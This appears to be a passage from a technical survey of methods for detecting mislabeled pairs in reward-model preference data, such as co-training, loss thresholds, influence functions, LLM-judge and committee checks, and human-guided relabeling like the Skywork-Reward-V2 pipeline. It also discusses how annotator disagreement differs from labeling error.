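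To test detection, Zhang, Jing and colleagues flipped 40 percent of the labels, trained the models and flagged the 40 percent of pairs with the highest final loss. Detection precision was 83 percent for Collaborative Reward Modeling, 78 percent for a standard reward model trained on everything, and 40 percent for random selection. Of the 40 flipped pairs in every 100, the collaborative method therefore found about 33 and the standard model about 31. Ranking pairs by the standard model's margin would give the same result as ranking them by its loss, so most of the detection didn't require a second model. The flips were also uniformly random, which made them easier to find than annotators' own errors.

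The reward models themselves differed more. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for models trained on HH-RLHF. RewardBench checks whether a reward model scores a response known to be better above a worse one.

| Training method | No injected noise | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 66.53 | 65.78 | 64.42 |
| One model filtering its own data | 71.24 | 70.39 | 67.56 |
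| Easy-to-hard order, no filter | 73.72 | 72.62 | 71.50 |
| Two models exchanging pairs, no ordering | 75.06 | 74.11 | 72.25 |
| Exchange and ordering | 77.63 | 76.19 | 74.36 |

At 40 percent noise, the ordering alone accounts for about seven of the ten points gained, even with every wrong label still in the data. The exchange adds nearly three more.

The gain is uneven across the benchmark's categories, so the overall score makes the improvement look broader than it was. At 40 percent noise, accuracy rose from 72.49 to 86.15 on reasoning but fell from 71.19 to 68.87 on safety and from 44.08 to 34.92 on the harder chat pairs. The unweighted average of the four categories rose by 1.5 points. On held-out HH-RLHF pairs, accuracy rose from 59.99 to 61.12.

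### Confirmation bias

A model that filters its own data can make its mistakes permanent. In ordinary training, the pairs it gets badly wrong have the largest gradient weights, which helps correct it. Filtering by the model's loss removes those pairs. Suppose early wrong labels have taught a model to favor confident but flawed proofs. Correctly labeled pairs then have the highest loss, so the filter drops them and keeps the mislabeled ones, which reinforces the mistake. Zhang, Jing and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

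They see this bias in the self-filtering model's score of 67.56 at 40 percent noise, the lowest of their variants. The strength of this evidence depends on whether that model also used the easy-to-hard order. If it did, the right baseline is the 71.50 for ordering without a filter, and filtering lowered the score by about four points. If it did not, the baseline is the standard model's 64.42, and filtering raised the score by about three points despite the bias. Either way, two models exchanging their selections did better than one model using its own.

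An exchange helps because the two models make different chance errors. If one model favors confident proofs and the other doesn't, the second model's selections still include the correctly labeled proofs, and training on these counteracts the first model's bias. The benefit depends on the exchange during training. Averaging two independently trained models gave only 68.79 without injected noise, while the two collaborating models scored 76.42 and 77.63 individually. Training two 3-billion-parameter Qwen models together took 2.6 times the computation of training one, about as much as training a single 7-billion-parameter model, and gave a better score (77.22 against 72.96).

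The exchange does not remove mistakes that both models share. Models with different pretraining should share fewer mistakes, but pairing a Llama with a Qwen model of about the same size scored 78.76, only about one point above pairing two Llamas or two Qwens. In robot control, *TREND* (2025) uses a similar exchange to train three reward models on one another's low-loss pairs.

### Two thresholds instead of one

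A loss high enough to justify ignoring a label may not be high enough to justify reversing it, so *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses separate thresholds for the two decisions. Its experiments use simulated robots, where a scripted teacher compares two short stretches of behavior by their true reward and then gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability.

RIME measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recorded label and the reward model's prediction. If the label names one winner, this divergence equals the loss on the pair. RIME keeps a pair if the divergence is below a lower threshold, flips its label if the divergence is above an upper threshold, and ignores the pair otherwise.

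The upper loss threshold is fixed at 3 ln 10, or about 6.91. A pair reaches it when the model assigns the recorded label a probability of one in a thousand, which corresponds to a margin of about −6.9. Reward scales vary between models, but the rule is demanding. The HH-RLHF pair about studying for a test has a mean margin of −5.86, so it would not qualify for flipping.

The lower threshold comes from a short argument. Suppose the loss on every correctly labeled pair is at most ρ. The model then gives each correct label a probability of at least e^(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − e^(−ρ) for the opposite label. A wrong label must therefore have a loss of at least

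−log(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −log ρ + ρ/2.

If ρ is 0.2, for example, wrong labels have losses above 1.7, far above those of correct labels. RIME estimates ρ as the largest loss among the pairs it trusted at the last update. It then adds a multiple of the standard deviation of the divergence, because correctly labeled pairs can also have a high loss when the robot starts behaving in new ways. The multiple shrinks from 3 to 1 during training, so the filter becomes stricter.

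The argument guarantees a gap only if ρ is below 0.69. A scripted teacher that compares exact rewards plausibly meets this condition, but human preferences easily violate it. Under a perfectly calibrated model, a correct label has a loss of 0.69 when annotators split evenly on the pair, and an honest minority label has a higher loss when they split unevenly. RIME would treat many of those labels as errors.

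On a simulated button-pressing task with 30 percent wrong labels, the full RIME method succeeded 80 percent of the time. The success rate was 51.4 percent without flipping, 35.1 percent without the lower threshold, and 22 percent for PEBBLE, the algorithm to which RIME adds its filter. The spread between runs was 20 to 30 points for most of these versions, so the exact contribution of each part is uncertain. A simpler method that dropped the pairs with the highest loss, up to 30 percent of all pairs, reached 74.1 percent, close to the full method.

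RIME also has to start from a reasonable reward model, since early filtering errors lead to later ones. Cheng and colleagues pretrained theirs on a signal that rewards exploration. Without this step, the score on a walking task with 30 percent noise fell from 741 to 457. In another test, five students without robotics training supplied 100 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Nearly 40 percent of their labels disagreed with an expert's reward function, but the robot still learned to do several backflips in a row with RIME.

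### Perplexity and a few clean pairs

A second model can also come from trusted data. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, train one on about 50 pairs with reliable labels and use it to check the rest. Their method, PerpCorrect, scores text by perplexity, which is low when a language model finds the text likely:

PPL = exp(−(1/t) Σ log π(s_i | s_<i)),

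where t is the number of tokens and π is the probability the model gives to each token after the ones before it. The score for a pair is

PPLDiff = log PPL(prompt + chosen) − log PPL(prompt + rejected).

A high score means the model assigns a lower likelihood to the chosen response than to the rejected one, which suggests the label is wrong. The score resembles an implicit reward margin with its sign reversed, except that it averages over tokens and doesn't compare the model with its initial version.

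Perplexity from an ordinary language model didn't separate correct labels from flipped ones. The PPLDiff values of both formed a single bell curve around zero, presumably because fluent bad answers are as likely as fluent good ones. Kong and colleagues therefore first trained the model on the clean pairs with DPO, and two overlapping curves appeared. Swapping the responses in a pair reverses the sign of its PPLDiff, so the curve for wrong labels should mirror the curve for correct ones. PerpCorrect fits two normal curves with means μ and −μ and the same standard deviation s, where ε is the share of wrong labels.

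It then adds the most reliable training pairs to the clean ones. Pairs with very low scores enter with their labels unchanged, pairs with very high scores enter flipped, and the model trains again. This repeats with more pairs each time, which pushes the two curves further apart. Finally, PerpCorrect flips every pair beyond the point where the curves cross. With μ negative for correct labels, that point is at

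x = (s² / 2|μ|) × log((1 − ε)/ε).

The cutoff is higher when wrong labels are rarer, so the method needs stronger evidence to flip a pair. For example, if μ is −1 and s is 1, the cutoff is 0.69 when 20 percent of labels are wrong and 0.20 when 40 percent are. A fixed cutoff on the margin does not adjust to the share of wrong labels.

Kong and colleagues tested this on Golden HH, a variant of HH-RLHF, with 40 percent of labels flipped. Accuracy at choosing the better response rose from 53.15 to 94.92 percent for Llama-2-7B trained with DPO, and from 86.29 to 93.17 percent for a separate reward model of the kind PPO uses. Accuracy was about 81 percent with 10 clean pairs, 95 percent with 50 and 96 percent with 200, so labeling more than 50 pairs improved accuracy only slightly.

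Golden HH is an easy test, though. Xu and colleagues, who used it to study instance-dependent noise, note that its chosen and rejected responses come from distinct distributions. Even a 1-billion-parameter model reaches almost 99 percent accuracy on it without injected noise. Fifty clean pairs may be enough to teach a model what the chosen responses look like, which would make flipped labels obvious. On OASST1, a more varied set of volunteer-written conversations, PerpCorrect raised a smaller model's accuracy from 52.42 to 68.49 percent at the same noise level, which is a real gain but far from a clean separation.

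### Measuring a pair's effect on trusted data

A high loss means that the model disagrees with a label, but it gives no indication of whether learning from that label would help. An influence function estimates this directly, as the change in loss on a trusted validation set when one training pair gains slightly more weight. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the idea to reward models. For a training pair d, the influence is

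I(d) = −∇L_val^T H^(−1) ∇L(d),

where ∇L_val is the gradient of the loss on the validation set, ∇L(d) is the gradient of the loss on the pair, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive value means that the pair raises validation loss and is probably harmful.

Substituting the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss, −σ(−m)∇m, gives

I(d) = σ(−m) × ∇L_val^T H^(−1) ∇m.

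The first factor is the gradient weight. The second factor can be positive or negative, depending on whether raising this pair's margin makes the model worse or better on trusted data. Two pairs with the same loss can therefore have opposite influence, and a detector needs this difference to separate a wrong label from an unusual but correct one.

The full calculation takes too much compute for a large model, so Min and colleagues approximated the inverse Hessian and compressed each pair's gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000. For 100,000 pairs, the compression took 11.1 hours on their hardware, and computing the influence values then took about a minute and a half.

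They tested the method on systematic errors instead of uniform flips. In a set of 15,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF, they changed 6.56 percent of the labels to favor longer responses. In another set, they changed 4.17 percent to favor sycophantic responses, which flatter or agree with the user. The trusted sets contained pairs whose chosen responses were helpful and concise, or helpful and not sycophantic. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen altered pair as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Influence reached 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. The other methods that ranked pairs by a score, including self-confidence, reached about 0.6. Since self-confidence gives the same order as loss, its result is fairly direct evidence that loss is poor at finding errors with a consistent pattern.

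The method also found errors in the original labels. People reviewed the 100 most harmful pairs according to the concise validation set, along with 100 random pairs.

| Sample | Mislabeled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs with the most harmful influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random pairs | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The flagged pairs were mislabeled more than three times as often as random ones, but fewer than half of them were mislabeled, even among the most extreme 100 of 15,000 pairs. Which labels are scored as harmful also depends on the trusted set. If that set favors short answers, some labels from annotators who had good reason to prefer a longer answer will be scored as harmful.

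Fifty trusted pairs were enough for good results, provided they resembled the training data. When the validation set came from HelpSteer2, a different preference dataset, the AUC for length errors fell to 0.62, hardly better than that of self-confidence.

The most helpful scores can be misleading too. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued DPO training on each third. Training on the least helpful third worsened performance on test pairs, as expected. Training on the middle third steadily improved it, while training on the most helpful third eventually caused overfitting, raising the margins of some test pairs at the expense of many others. They conclude that a validation set is an imperfect stand-in for human preferences, and that a detector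 should treat both ends of the scale as suspect. They also found that a pair could help one model and harm another, so a list of pairs flagged with one model may not suit another.

A faster substitute for influence scores compares two losses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues train a second model on the validation data and subtract its loss on each pair from the current model's loss. If the loss is high under the current model but low under the second, the pair probably contains something the current model hasn't learned. If both losses are high, the label is more likely to be wrong. The difference had a correlation of 0.77 with influence on a 0.6-billion-parameter model. For a 1-billion-parameter model, scoring the 5,000 pairs by influence took about ten hours, while computing both sets of losses took five minutes, not counting the training of the second model.

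### Rare but correct pairs

The small-loss principle identifies labels that fit a common pattern, so it can miss correct labels that don't. A dataset may contain only a few pairs in which the right answer is to correct a false premise, or to give a short reply where most annotators wanted a long one. A model learns such cases late, so their loss stays high for much of training, as it does for mislabeled pairs.

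A loss filter's overall precision doesn't show how many correct but rare pairs it discards. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 pairs, 10,000 are mislabeled and 5,000 are correct but rare. The filter flags 7,000 of the mislabeled pairs, 3,000 of the rare ones and 1,700 of the remaining 85,000. Its precision is 60 percent, and discarding the flagged pairs cuts the error rate from 10 percent to 3.4 percent. But this also removes three fifths of the correct examples of rare cases, which would barely change the model's accuracy on an ordinary test set. The nine-point drop on hard chat pairs under Collaborative Reward Modeling may have happened this way, although noise that heavy could have caused it in other ways.

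Consistent errors cause the opposite problem, because their loss is low. Xu and colleagues flipped labels with a rule based on features such as response length and perplexity, so similar pairs tended to flip together. With 40 percent of Golden HH labels flipped this way, ROPO, a method that filters partly by loss, fell from 98.80 to 62.00 percent accuracy. Ordinary DPO fell to 58.63 percent, so the filtering recovered very little. Xu and colleagues' own method stayed at 98.83 percent, but it could use response length, one of the features that determined the flips.

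More passes through the data don't reliably separate rare cases from errors, because a large model eventually memorizes both. A trusted set can separate them, but only for the kinds of prompt it covers. If its 50 pairs include no corrections of false premises, there is no reason to expect a model trained on them to assign such labels a lower loss than the current model does.

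## Checking labels with outside models and people

Developers can't use margins and training losses to find an error repeated throughout the dataset, so they also need judgments from outside it. These can come from a general language model, reward models that other groups trained on other data, or people who check more carefully than the original annotators did.

### Language models as judges

The simplest outside detector prompts a language model to score both responses and flags the pair if the rejected one scores higher. Yeh and Li tested this with GPT-4o.

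Language model judges have a known position bias. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on preference pairs, and all nine leaned toward the response labeled A even though the prompt warned against it. Yeh and Li put the two responses in random order, so the bias doesn't favor chosen or rejected responses overall, but it remains in each verdict. Suppose a judge gives the first response an extra half point. A response that is better by a full point wins in either order. If the two differ by less than half a point, the first one wins, so random ordering makes the verdict random. In a dataset with 20,000 such near-ties, the judge would flag about 10,000 of them regardless of their labels.

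Judging each pair in both orders exposes these cases. In *DMoERM*, Quan (2024) had Baidu's Ernie Bot label pairs for single qualities such as empathy. Quan queried it twice per pair with the positions swapped and kept only the pairs with matching verdicts, which also removed pairs whose responses barely differed. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the same swap when language models compare websites, but averages the accuracy of the two passes. Keeping the verdicts separate is more useful for cleaning, because two verdicts against the label suggest an error, while conflicting verdicts suggest a near-tie.

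Swapping doesn't help with biases that depend on the response itself. A judge that favors long answers will make the same mistake in both orders.

Judges are also wrong fairly often, which lowers precision when most labels are right. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy against human preferences in HH-RLHF was 74.7 percent. If a judge that is right 75 percent of the time checks 100 pairs, 15 of them mislabeled, it flags about 11 of the wrong labels and 21 of the correct ones, for a precision of 35 percent. Discarding the flagged pairs would cut the error rate from 15 to about 6 percent, but it would also remove a third of the data.

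The same caution applies to a single outside reward model. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, scored five public preference datasets with FsfairX, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. In four of them, FsfairX gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs. The share was higher in the fifth, a coding dataset, perhaps because syntax errors and missing features are easy to recognize. But when Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested FsfairX in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, it matched only 63.1 percent of human choices from Chatbot Arena and scored 61.1 percent on pairs where a known solution settles which answer is correct. Many of its disagreements with the datasets could therefore be its own errors.

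Outside filters can also change what a dataset covers. Djuhera and colleagues first combined the five datasets using filters for prompt quality, difficulty and FsfairX scores. Requests for information made up 28.5 percent of the combined dataset, compared with 48.6 percent of TuluDPO, its largest source. They then added about 20,000 pairs, mainly for math, code and instruction following, some with lower-quality prompts. The average benchmark score of a Llama model trained on the data rose from 54.16 to 56.04.

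### Committees of reward models

Combining votes from several reward models can cancel out some of their individual mistakes. Yeh and Li used six high-ranking public reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard. A model votes against a label if it scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one, so differences in reward scale between models don't matter. The majority rule flags a pair if at least four models vote against its label, and the unanimous rule requires all six.

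The table shows what each rule would do with 100,000 pairs, 10,000 of them mislabeled, if every model were right 80 percent of the time.

| Committee and rule | Wrong labels flagged | Correct labels flagged | Detection precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, majority | 9,000 | 1,500 | 86% |
| Independent errors, unanimous | 2,600 | 6 | 99.8% |
| Identical errors, either rule | 8,000 | 18,000 | 31% |

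If the models' errors are independent, the unanimous rule is almost never wrong, but it misses about three quarters of the mislabeled pairs. Using six models is no better than using one if they all make the same errors.

Yeh and Li examined 50 HH-RLHF pairs that only GPT-4o flagged and 50 that only the majority rule flagged. Most had two responses of similar quality, such as two harmful answers. Yeh and Li suggest that a single judge, forced to choose, keeps about half of these pairs, while a committee splits its votes and removes more. But the majority rule removes a pair only when at least four of the six models oppose its label, so it keeps a pair that splits them three to three. If the models voted by independent coin flips, the rule would remove only 34 percent of pairs. The committee would remove more of these pairs than GPT-4o only if its members tended to oppose the same labels. Yeh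 and Li had no verified labels, so they could not measure how many errors either detector missed.

Another option is to send disagreements for further review. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds preference pairs from records of AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks. Three language models score each record from 1 to 5, and the median becomes its score. If their scores differ by two points or more, or they disagree about a critical fault, the record gets a second review and is dropped if it is still ambiguous. A separate judge then compares the two records in each pair and confirms or rejects the preference.

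Two people audited 291 pairs. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 across task types. This agreement between the two people shows that the pairs mostly have clear answers, but it doesn't measure the panel's precision.

### Shared ancestry

Real committees are closer to the identical case than their size suggests. Kohli estimated how many independent votes a panel of k judges is worth from φ, the average correlation between their errors:

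n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

On 1,000 RewardBench pairs, the nine language models had an average correlation (φ) of 0.44, so their nine votes carried about as much information as two independent votes. The majority verdict was right 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 95.5 percent for the best single judge. Independent judges of the same quality would together have reached 99.5 percent. Adding more judges of this kind would barely help, because the effective number of independent votes can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.3.

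Kohli also asked the nine models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, but 9.1 percent of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02 percent would have been wrong. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 annotators, so some of these items may be ambiguous. But even on items where at least 80 percent of annotators agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes. Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem, since each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from two companies.

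Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench directly or indirectly used the same base model or very similar training data. Yeh and Li drew their committee of six from the top of this leaderboard. If the six models' errors are as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, their votes carry about as much information as 1.9 independent votes.

A cleaning method can also look better than it is when the reward model used to evaluate it is related to the committee models that selected the data. Yeh and Li's main gold reward came from URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, which was not on the committee. But Liu and colleagues list URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B as a derivative of the Skywork-Reward series, which dominates the leaderboard. If some committee members also derive from that series, a policy trained on their selections could score well partly because the evaluator shares their biases. Yeh and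 Li also checked their results with other gold reward models.

### Sending the hardest pairs to people

Human checks avoid this common origin but cost too much to use on every pair. RLTHF (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues) uses a reward model to select which pairs people should label.

In RLTHF, GPT-4o labels the dataset and a reward model trains on those labels. RLTHF then sorts the pairs by the reward model's margin, from largest to smallest, which gives a curve with two sharp bends. Before the upper bend, the "elbow", margins are large and GPT-4o's labels are mostly right. After the lower bend, the "knee", margins are small or negative and the labels are least accurate. RLTHF also marks a "reflection point", where the margin is the negative of the elbow's (−3 if the elbow is at +3). People start labeling at this point, and RLTHF automatically flips the labels beyond it (discussed in a later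 section).

The next reward model trains on the human labels and on GPT-4o's labels from the high-margin end of the curve. RLTHF repeats each human label, four times in most tests, because there are too few human labels to outweigh GPT-4o's. It also leaves out some pairs just above the knee, where GPT-4o's labels are less reliable. The new model produces a new curve, and people label the hardest pairs on it.

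RLTHF used a random quarter of HH-RLHF, and its final reward model could then label the rest. Accuracy on test pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7 percent to 89.6 percent with human labels for 6 percent of the full dataset, or 24 percent of the quarter. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs raised accuracy by only about one point. In a separate test, accuracy after five rounds was 87.7 percent with the full method, 75.7 percent without human labels, and 75.8 percent with human labels but without repeating them or leaving out pairs near the knee.

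Nearly 90 percent is surprisingly high for HH-RLHF, because the ten reward models discussed earlier contradicted about a quarter of the HH-RLHF labels they had trained on. The human labels in the RLTHF test were probably more consistent than the original HH-RLHF labels, which would make GPT-4o's mistakes easier to find.

RLTHF also risks sending people to the pairs they label least reliably, and it counts each of their answers several times. A policy trained with DPO on RLTHF's labels won 58.1 percent of comparisons with its starting model, while one trained on the full set of human labels won 55.7 percent. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the human labels, which they say also cluster around the knee, where RLTHF asks people for labels.

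Asking more people helps only modestly. If each annotator is right 65 percent of the time on these pairs, a majority of three is right 72 percent of the time. Giving annotators better information may help more, and the largest published cleaning effort tested this.

### The Skywork-Reward-V2 pipeline

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million to train their Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models. More than 99 percent of the pairs contain text written by language models. The pipeline has one stage with human annotators and one without.

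In the human stage, language models first note each pair's task type, whether the preference is objective, how controversial it is, what qualities the user wants, and how to judge the responses. In a check of 500 pairs, people agreed with the task type 96 percent of the time and with the objectivity rating 87 percent.

Annotators then label some of the pairs using these notes. They must check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they make the final decision themselves. Their labels are called gold, and labels from language models are called silver. Annotators prioritize objective, uncontroversial pairs and discard those they cannot decide, so the gold set is mostly clear cases.

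This stage runs for eight rounds. In each round, a reward model trains on the silver labels and then scores the gold pairs. If p is the probability it gives to a gold label, that pair brings in k similar pairs from the unverified pool:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = ⌈8(1 − p)⌉ if p > 0.5

A gold pair that the model gets wrong therefore brings in eight new pairs. A gold pair with p = 0.7 brings in three, and one with p = 0.95 brings in one. As in RLTHF, this directs effort to the kinds of pair the model does worst on, but here language models label most of the new pairs. Their prompts include up to eight similar gold pairs as examples. Each model answers several times, and the pipeline combines each model's answers before combining the results across models.

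The human stage produced about 1 million pairs. Liu and colleagues say only that people fully verified fewer than 500,000 of them. Their team made 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, which implies roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Each pair cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

The automatic stage filters the remaining pairs with two reward models: the best model from the human stage and a gold reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. A pair stays if the gold model agrees with its label and either the best model or the language-model judges also agree. The judges run only on pairs where the best model disagrees with the label, which saves a lot of computation. Any positive margin counts as agreement, whether it is 0.01 or 5.

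Liu and colleagues discarded the other 14 million pairs, although they flipped some of them to train an experimental model (discussed later).

The gold model has an advantage over a committee of public reward models because it isn't trained on unverified public labels. But it isn't independent of the best model, because the judges that produced the best model's silver labels had gold pairs in their prompts. An error in the annotation guidelines could affect both models.

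### What human checking added

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the pipeline in the first round of the human stage by comparing the resulting reward models' average scores across several benchmarks. Filtering with language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points. Adding similar gold examples to the language models' prompts raised it by 0.9 points over prompts without examples.

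A second experiment varied the help that annotators received.

| Annotation method | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reward model | 71.0 | – |
| People see only the conversation and responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| People also see the language models' notes | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full protocol, with search and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same annotators worked on a different set of pairs for each method. Before annotation, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotation could come from differences between the sets. The gain from the full protocol is much too large to come from those differences. Unaided human relabeling therefore added little more than language models did, and most of the benefit came from giving people the means to check facts and code.

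Agreement with the gold labels shows a similar pattern.

| Annotation method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

Even on objective pairs, people without these tools disagreed with about one gold label in five. The 93 percent is probably somewhat too high, because the prompt's examples come from the same gold set as the test pairs.

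The benefit of human guidance grew over several rounds. After eight rounds, a reward model trained on the original labels scored 72.2. Filtering with language models and the best reward model raised this to 74.2, while filtering with human guidance raised it to 79.0.

These results may underestimate what language models can now do alone. Newer models have overtaken early judges such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Liu and colleagues could not afford to use the strongest reasoning models throughout. When they combined all their judges, including some stronger later ones, the combination beat their best reward model on two benchmarks of objectively correct answers. On a benchmark of human preferences from Chatbot Arena, it scored 75.7 percent, below the reward model's 79.8 percent. Language-model judges therefore seem better suited to checking math and code labels than labels that depend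 on taste.

### How often people agreed with the filter

Liu and colleagues also had people judge random samples of the pairs that the automatic stage kept and of those it flipped. For comparison, they repeated the test with two of the company's older reward models as filters. The "flipped" column shows the share of flagged pairs on which people also rejected the original label, which directly measures detection precision.

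| Filter | Agreement on kept pairs | Agreement on flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Older 8B Llama model | 69% | 57% |
| Older 27B Gemma model | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from the human stage | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models together | 86% | 92% |

Combining the older models gave no improvement over the Gemma model alone, as expected if they make similar mistakes. With either as the filter, around 40 percent of flips would have replaced a label that people preferred. The gold model did much better. Liu and colleagues don't give the sample sizes, so small differences in the table may not mean much. The gold model would have an advantage if the people in this test followed the same guidelines as those who labeled its training data.

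The full filter's 92 percent precision also depends on how many of the original labels were wrong. If the samples represent all 40 million pairs, with 26 million kept and 14 million flagged, people would reject about 41 percent of the original labels. Random flagging would then have 41 percent precision, so the older models' 57 to 61 percent is a modest improvement. The same figures imply that the full filter catches about 78 percent of wrong labels and flags about 5 percent of correct ones. At those rates, its precision would fall to about 65 percent on a dataset with 10 percent wrong labels.

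## What the flagged pairs turn out to be

Reviewers can reject a flagged label even when it accurately records what the annotator preferred. For example, human reviewers agreed with 92 percent of the label flips made by Skywork's full filter, but if they followed stricter guidelines than the original annotators, some of those flips replaced honest preferences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences are ill-defined or vary between people even under a structured annotation protocol. Some flagged pairs have two poor responses, which the next section covers. The rest may be errors, contested comparisons or a mix of both.

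### Two explanations for a 70–30 split

Suppose 100 pairs offer the same choice between style A and style B, each labeled by one annotator, and 70 labels favor A while 30 favor B. This split could mean that everyone prefers A and 30 percent of the labels were flipped by accident, or that 70 percent of annotators prefer A and 30 percent prefer B. Saravanan and colleagues proved that, for anonymous labels like these, it is impossible to tell from the counts alone which explanation is right.

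If 70 of 100 labels prefer response A and 30 prefer B, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by ln(70/30) = 0.85. All 30 labels for B then have a margin of −0.85, whether they are mistakes or sincere choices. If a detector flags 80 percent of the labels for B and none of the labels for A, discarding the flagged pairs leaves 70 labels for A and 6 for B, which raises the optimal reward gap to ln(70/6) = 2.46. Flipping them instead leaves 94 and 6, for a gap of ln(94/6) = 2.75.

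| What annotators really prefer | Correct margin | Uncleaned | After discarding | After flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prefer A, 30% of labels flipped | Unlimited | 0.85 | 2.46 | 2.75 |
| 85% prefer A, 21% of labels flipped | 1.73 | 0.85 | 2.46 | 2.75 |
| 70% prefer A, no labels flipped | 0.85 | 0.85 | 2.46 | 2.75 |

In the top row, everyone prefers A, and cleaning improves the model's estimate of that share from 70 percent to 92 or 94 percent. A unanimous preference has no finite Bradley–Terry margin, so a larger margin is always closer to the truth. In the bottom row, the margin was already exact before cleaning, and cleaning makes the model estimate that almost no one prefers B when a substantial minority does. The middle row is probably more typical of real data. There, the right amount of cleaning is to discard 59 percent of the labels for B, and discarding 80 percent is too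 much.

Testing on fresh labels from the same annotators doesn't show which row applies, because a model that always prefers A will match 70 percent of those labels in all three cases, before and after cleaning.

The inflated margin matters most when one quality has to be weighed against another. Suppose A is a bulleted list, B is plain prose, and a factual mistake lowers a response's reward by 2 points. Before cleaning, accurate prose scores 1.15 points higher than a list with a mistake. After flipping, the list with the mistake scores 0.75 points higher. Even without cleaning, a policy trained hard enough on the original margin of 0.85 would produce mostly lists, so cleaning strengthens a bias toward the majority that standard reward modeling already has.

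### Why annotators disagree

Datasets with several labels per pair offer more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual annotations from two such datasets for *Diverging Preferences*. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 response pairs and could mark a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and Zhang and colleagues treated the difference between an annotator's scores for the two responses as a preference.

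A pair counted as diverging if its annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this measure, 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

The original HelpSteer2 release left out much of this disagreement because its creators dropped the pairs with high disagreement, keeping about 10,000 of 12,000, and published only average scores. They have since released the individual annotations, and Xu and colleagues, in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, want other dataset creators to do the same.

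Zhang and colleagues used 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to develop a list of causes of annotator disagreement. Three of the researchers then classified another 50 pairs from each dataset. Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100 percent.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
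| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

More than 75 percent of the disagreements involved issues like verbosity, complexity or an unclear prompt. In one HelpSteer2 example, a user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the model described itself as a robust, scalable server. In the other, it printed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request.

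The last row of the table covers errors in the responses, such as false statements, not annotator errors. An annotator may have mislabeled a pair because they missed a false statement, but noticing the statement and considering it minor is not a labeling error. The share of mislabeled pairs could therefore be lower than 14 or 24 percent.

The share of disagreements caused by annotation error could also be higher, because the list has no category for a tired annotator or a wrong click. Zhang and colleagues classified the pairs without asking the annotators for their reasons. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a careless label would probably be attributed to one of those differences. Xu and colleagues interpret the results to mean that pure annotation error accounts for less than a quarter of the disagreements, but the classification can't establish that.

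On each diverging MultiPref pair, at least a quarter of the annotators preferred the less popular response or had no preference. If a developer kept one randomly chosen annotator's label per pair, sincere dissenting labels like these could make up around a tenth of the dataset. A detector would have to avoid flagging most of them to achieve high precision on real errors.

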